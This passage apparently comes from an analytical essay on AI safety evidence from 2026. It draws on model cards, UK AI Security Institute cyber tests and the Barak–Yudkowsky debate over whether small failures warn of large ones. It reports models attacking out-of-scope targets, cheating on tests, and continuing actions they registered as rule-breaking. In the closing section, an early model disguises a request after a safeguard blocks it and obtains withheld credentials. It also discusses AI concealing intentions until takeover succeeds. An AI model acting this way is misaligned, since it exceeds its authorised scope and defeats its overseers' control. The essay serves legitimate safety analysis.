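Later cards don't show a steady trend. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, behaved slightly worse in tests than Mythos Preview and about as well as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that it still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated the alignment risk of the more capable Fable 5 as very low and found nothing new of concern in Opus 5. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.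 Anthropic therefore seems to have encountered a better-behaved but riskier model once, and such models don't yet seem to be a regular result of increasing capability.

### Two OpenAI models and several tests

OpenAI is more optimistic about its own progress. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

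An outside test gave the opposite order. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs with safeguards off, while Sol did so in 6.3%.

Two models in one setting are too few to show that more capable models are more dangerous, and Astra and Sol differ in training as well as capability. The result also reflects skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model may try to attack and fail. Rates like these depend heavily on the test. In an earlier set of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Sol attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The ordinary version of Astra has safeguards that the institute's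 test left out, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. It also does not measure severity, since nobody was harmed.

### Whether small failures warn of large ones

If severe failures are too rare to count, researchers may have to learn about them from milder ones. A dispute over the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns how well this works. In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In its review, Lawfare lists three questions that they leave unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

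Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in his essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that AI capabilities grow continuously, so people will have more than one chance to get safety right. If alignment methods are failing, he expects accidents of increasing size long before one that could kill everybody. He argues that there are many stages between an AI that leaks private data and one that causes extinction, and that researchers can see at each stage which methods still work.

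Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Methods people develop before the gap have to work after it on the first try. The book's online supplement compares this to testing a colleague as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. He may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

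Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bobs, who would run a town, then a province and only later a country. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Another commenter added that a difference between two situations doesn't prove that methods won't carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

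In the longer discussion of Barak's essay, several commenters try to explain how there might be no warnings. In one example, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by a percentage point a day, and it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%, so its overseers would see nothing unusual for 22 days. Barak replied that with many copies of an AI, and similar ones from several companies, some would probably give themselves away. But if one copy of a model has good reason to wait, the others probably do too, so his answer is more convincing when the models come from different companies.

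A researcher who had worked with Barak on a paper about deceptive AI argued that as models get better at recognising tests, and developers train against whatever misbehaviour they observe, the observed rate could fall to zero without anyone having fixed the cause. Another commenter thought current methods gradually reduce the probability of failure but not its severity. Such methods would leave the worst case as bad as before.

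Barak doesn't think AI is safe by default. He accepts that the failures could keep growing and that people could explain them away or fail to fix them. Some commenters thought developers were already patching individual faults without fixing the underlying problem.

Much of the disagreement is about whether large failures have the same causes as small ones. For accidents, they often will. An agent that shuts down too many jobs on a server could do the same to a hospital's computers, and fixing the habit in one place may well fix it in the other. Inferring from small failures to large ones is much weaker for an AI that behaves well because it can't yet win, since its good record doesn't show how it would behave once it could. The incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, confirm Barak's expectation that failures would become visible and more serious. But they don't settle the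 dispute, because Yudkowsky's side also expects visible failures from models that are not yet good at hiding them.

Wang tested a modest version of this inference by using each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions put the models in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.44, but they were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The slope was about the same on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The problems with the scoring make this result only suggestive, but a developer who extrapolated from easy questions would usually have underestimated the number of severe errors on hard ones.

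### Noticing mistakes and limiting the damage

Severity could also fall as systems improve. Suppose an error costs the grocery $100 an hour until the agent reverses it. An agent that reverses it after one hour instead of ten does a tenth of the damage. If the agent also makes a tenth as many errors, the expected harm falls a hundredfold. People can also use capable AI to defend themselves, and Barak expects this to make society harder to damage as models improve. Developers add protections too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes cyber safeguards that the company strengthened with each launch after February 2026.

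But an agent will reverse an action only if it treats the action as a mistake. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions and often found signs that the model represented its action as breaking the rules but continued anyway. These cases directly support the objection to Hibbard and Loosemore that an AI can know what people want and still not do it. Axios reports that when the UK AI Security Institute questioned models that had cheated in its tests, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

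Limits on access don't depend on the agent's judgement. In the heavy-tailed example, one breakdown in 1,000 cost $10 million and the average was about $10,100. If the owner caps the agent's spending so that no breakdown can cost more than $10,000, the average falls to about $110, so the expected harm is about 99% lower even though the agent breaks down just as often. Even a cap that fails one time in ten would cut the average to about $1,100, which is nearly the same reduction in expected harm as making the agent break down a tenth as often.

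Such limits have worked on real models, though imperfectly. When an early version of Mythos Preview tried to start a process with more permissions than it was allowed, a safeguard blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, tried to disguise the request, and was blocked again. In several other cases, early versions obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a separate risk report, Anthropic notes that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. A cap that fails one time in ten with today's agent may therefore fail more often with a more capable one, unless the agent's owner also strengthens the cap.
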